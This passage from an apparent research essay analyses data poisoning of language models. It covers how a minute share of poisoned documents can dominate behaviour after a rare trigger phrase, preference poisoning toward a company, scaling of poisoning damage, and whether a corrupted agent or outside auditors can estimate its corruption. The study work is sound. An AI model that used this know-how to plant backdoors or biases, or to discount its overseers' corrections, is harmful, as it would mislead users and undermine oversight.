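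The contamination formula suggests why such a small share can be enough. Conditioning on an event B can raise the contaminating fraction to ε/[(1 − ε)g(B) + ε]. Suppose ε is 0.0000016, the share for the largest model, and g(B), the phrase's probability in clean text, is one in a billion. The fraction given the phrase is then 0.9994, so almost everything the model has learned about what follows the phrase comes from the poisoned documents.

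*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured a less specialised effect, a preference for one company over its rival. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and poisoned text made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of their training data. The poisoning clearly shifted the models' preferences towards the favoured company. The size of such a shift doesn't give a value of ε, because the score counts how often a model assigns the favoured wording a higher probability, and a small change in probability can reverse many of those comparisons.

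In these experiments, a given share of poisoned text had roughly the same effect across model sizes before instruction tuning, although the largest model saw twenty times as much poisoned text as the smallest. This differs from the backdoor result, where the number of documents mattered. A plausible reason is that ordinary text also discusses the companies and competes with the poisoned claims, but almost never contains a backdoor's phrase. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

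Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study how poisoning affects a model's predictions of clean text. They describe the training data as (1 − ε)P + εQ, which is the contamination model applied to data. They prove that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-defined optimum, the damage generally grows like ε². In their language models, it grew like a non-integer power of ε that changed with model size and training time.

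They reproduced such powers in a regression model where large values are rare but not very rare: the chance of a value exceeding t falls like t^(−k). If the number of unknowns grows in proportion to the number of examples, the damage grows like ε^(k/(k+2)). If the number of examples grows large first, the damage grows like ε^(2−2/k). For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, the two expressions equal about 0.046 and 0.001, ignoring constant factors. So the effect of bad data depends on how the system learns, even when someone knows the exact share of bad data.

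### Can a corrupted agent judge its own ε?

An agent that estimates its own ε has to use the beliefs it is trying to assess. How far this can mislead the agent depends on the type of corruption. Suppose the clean prior gives a 20 percent probability to the hypothesis that at least a tenth of the agent's beliefs are corrupt. If the corruption only added beliefs and ε is 0.1, the prior the agent holds still gives this hypothesis at least 18 percent. If the corruption could also delete beliefs, the agent's prior may give the hypothesis zero probability, and then no evidence will raise it. An adversary could also plant an exaggerated estimate of ε, which would make the agent too cautious to act.

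One reply is that somebody outside the agent should set the value. Outsiders may know where the training data came from, and they can sometimes train a matched model without the suspect documents. If that model's beliefs stand in for g, then since p(A) is at least (1 − ε)g(A),

ε ≥ 1 − p(A)/g(A)

for every event A, provided the corruption only added beliefs. Suppose the clean model gives "unsafe" a probability of 1 percent and the suspect model gives it 0.1 percent. Then either nine tenths of the held prior is corrupt or the corruption deleted something. The agent could not have learned this from p alone.

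The comparison covers only the questions the outsiders think to ask. Souly and colleagues warn that ordinary evaluations can miss backdoors. If a million random test prompts reveal no fault, the evaluators can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about three prompts per million trigger one. But a fault tied to one rare situation could still occur every time that situation arises.

The ε that outsiders choose must also take effect regardless of what the agent believes. If the agent treats "ε = 0.01" as testimony, its held prior determines how far to believe it, and a planted belief that the outsiders are mistaken would lead the agent to disregard it. A separate guardrail could avoid this by applying the worst-case formula with a fixed ε. However, if the guardrail takes its probability of "unsafe" from the held prior, that probability may still be corrupt.

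Setting ε from outside therefore avoids the circularity only if the outsiders' errors are independent of the agent's. They aren't independent if the outsiders audit the agent's training data using the agent itself or another model trained on the same documents. The outsiders may also want a particular answer, and a developer who wants the operator's process to run only has to write 0.008 instead of 0.009. This would be harder to hide if the developer had to publish the switching value and defend the claim that ε is below it. The developer would also have to specify which kind of corruption was possible, because the operator's switching value is 0.90 if the corruption could only add beliefs and 0.0089 if it could delete them.
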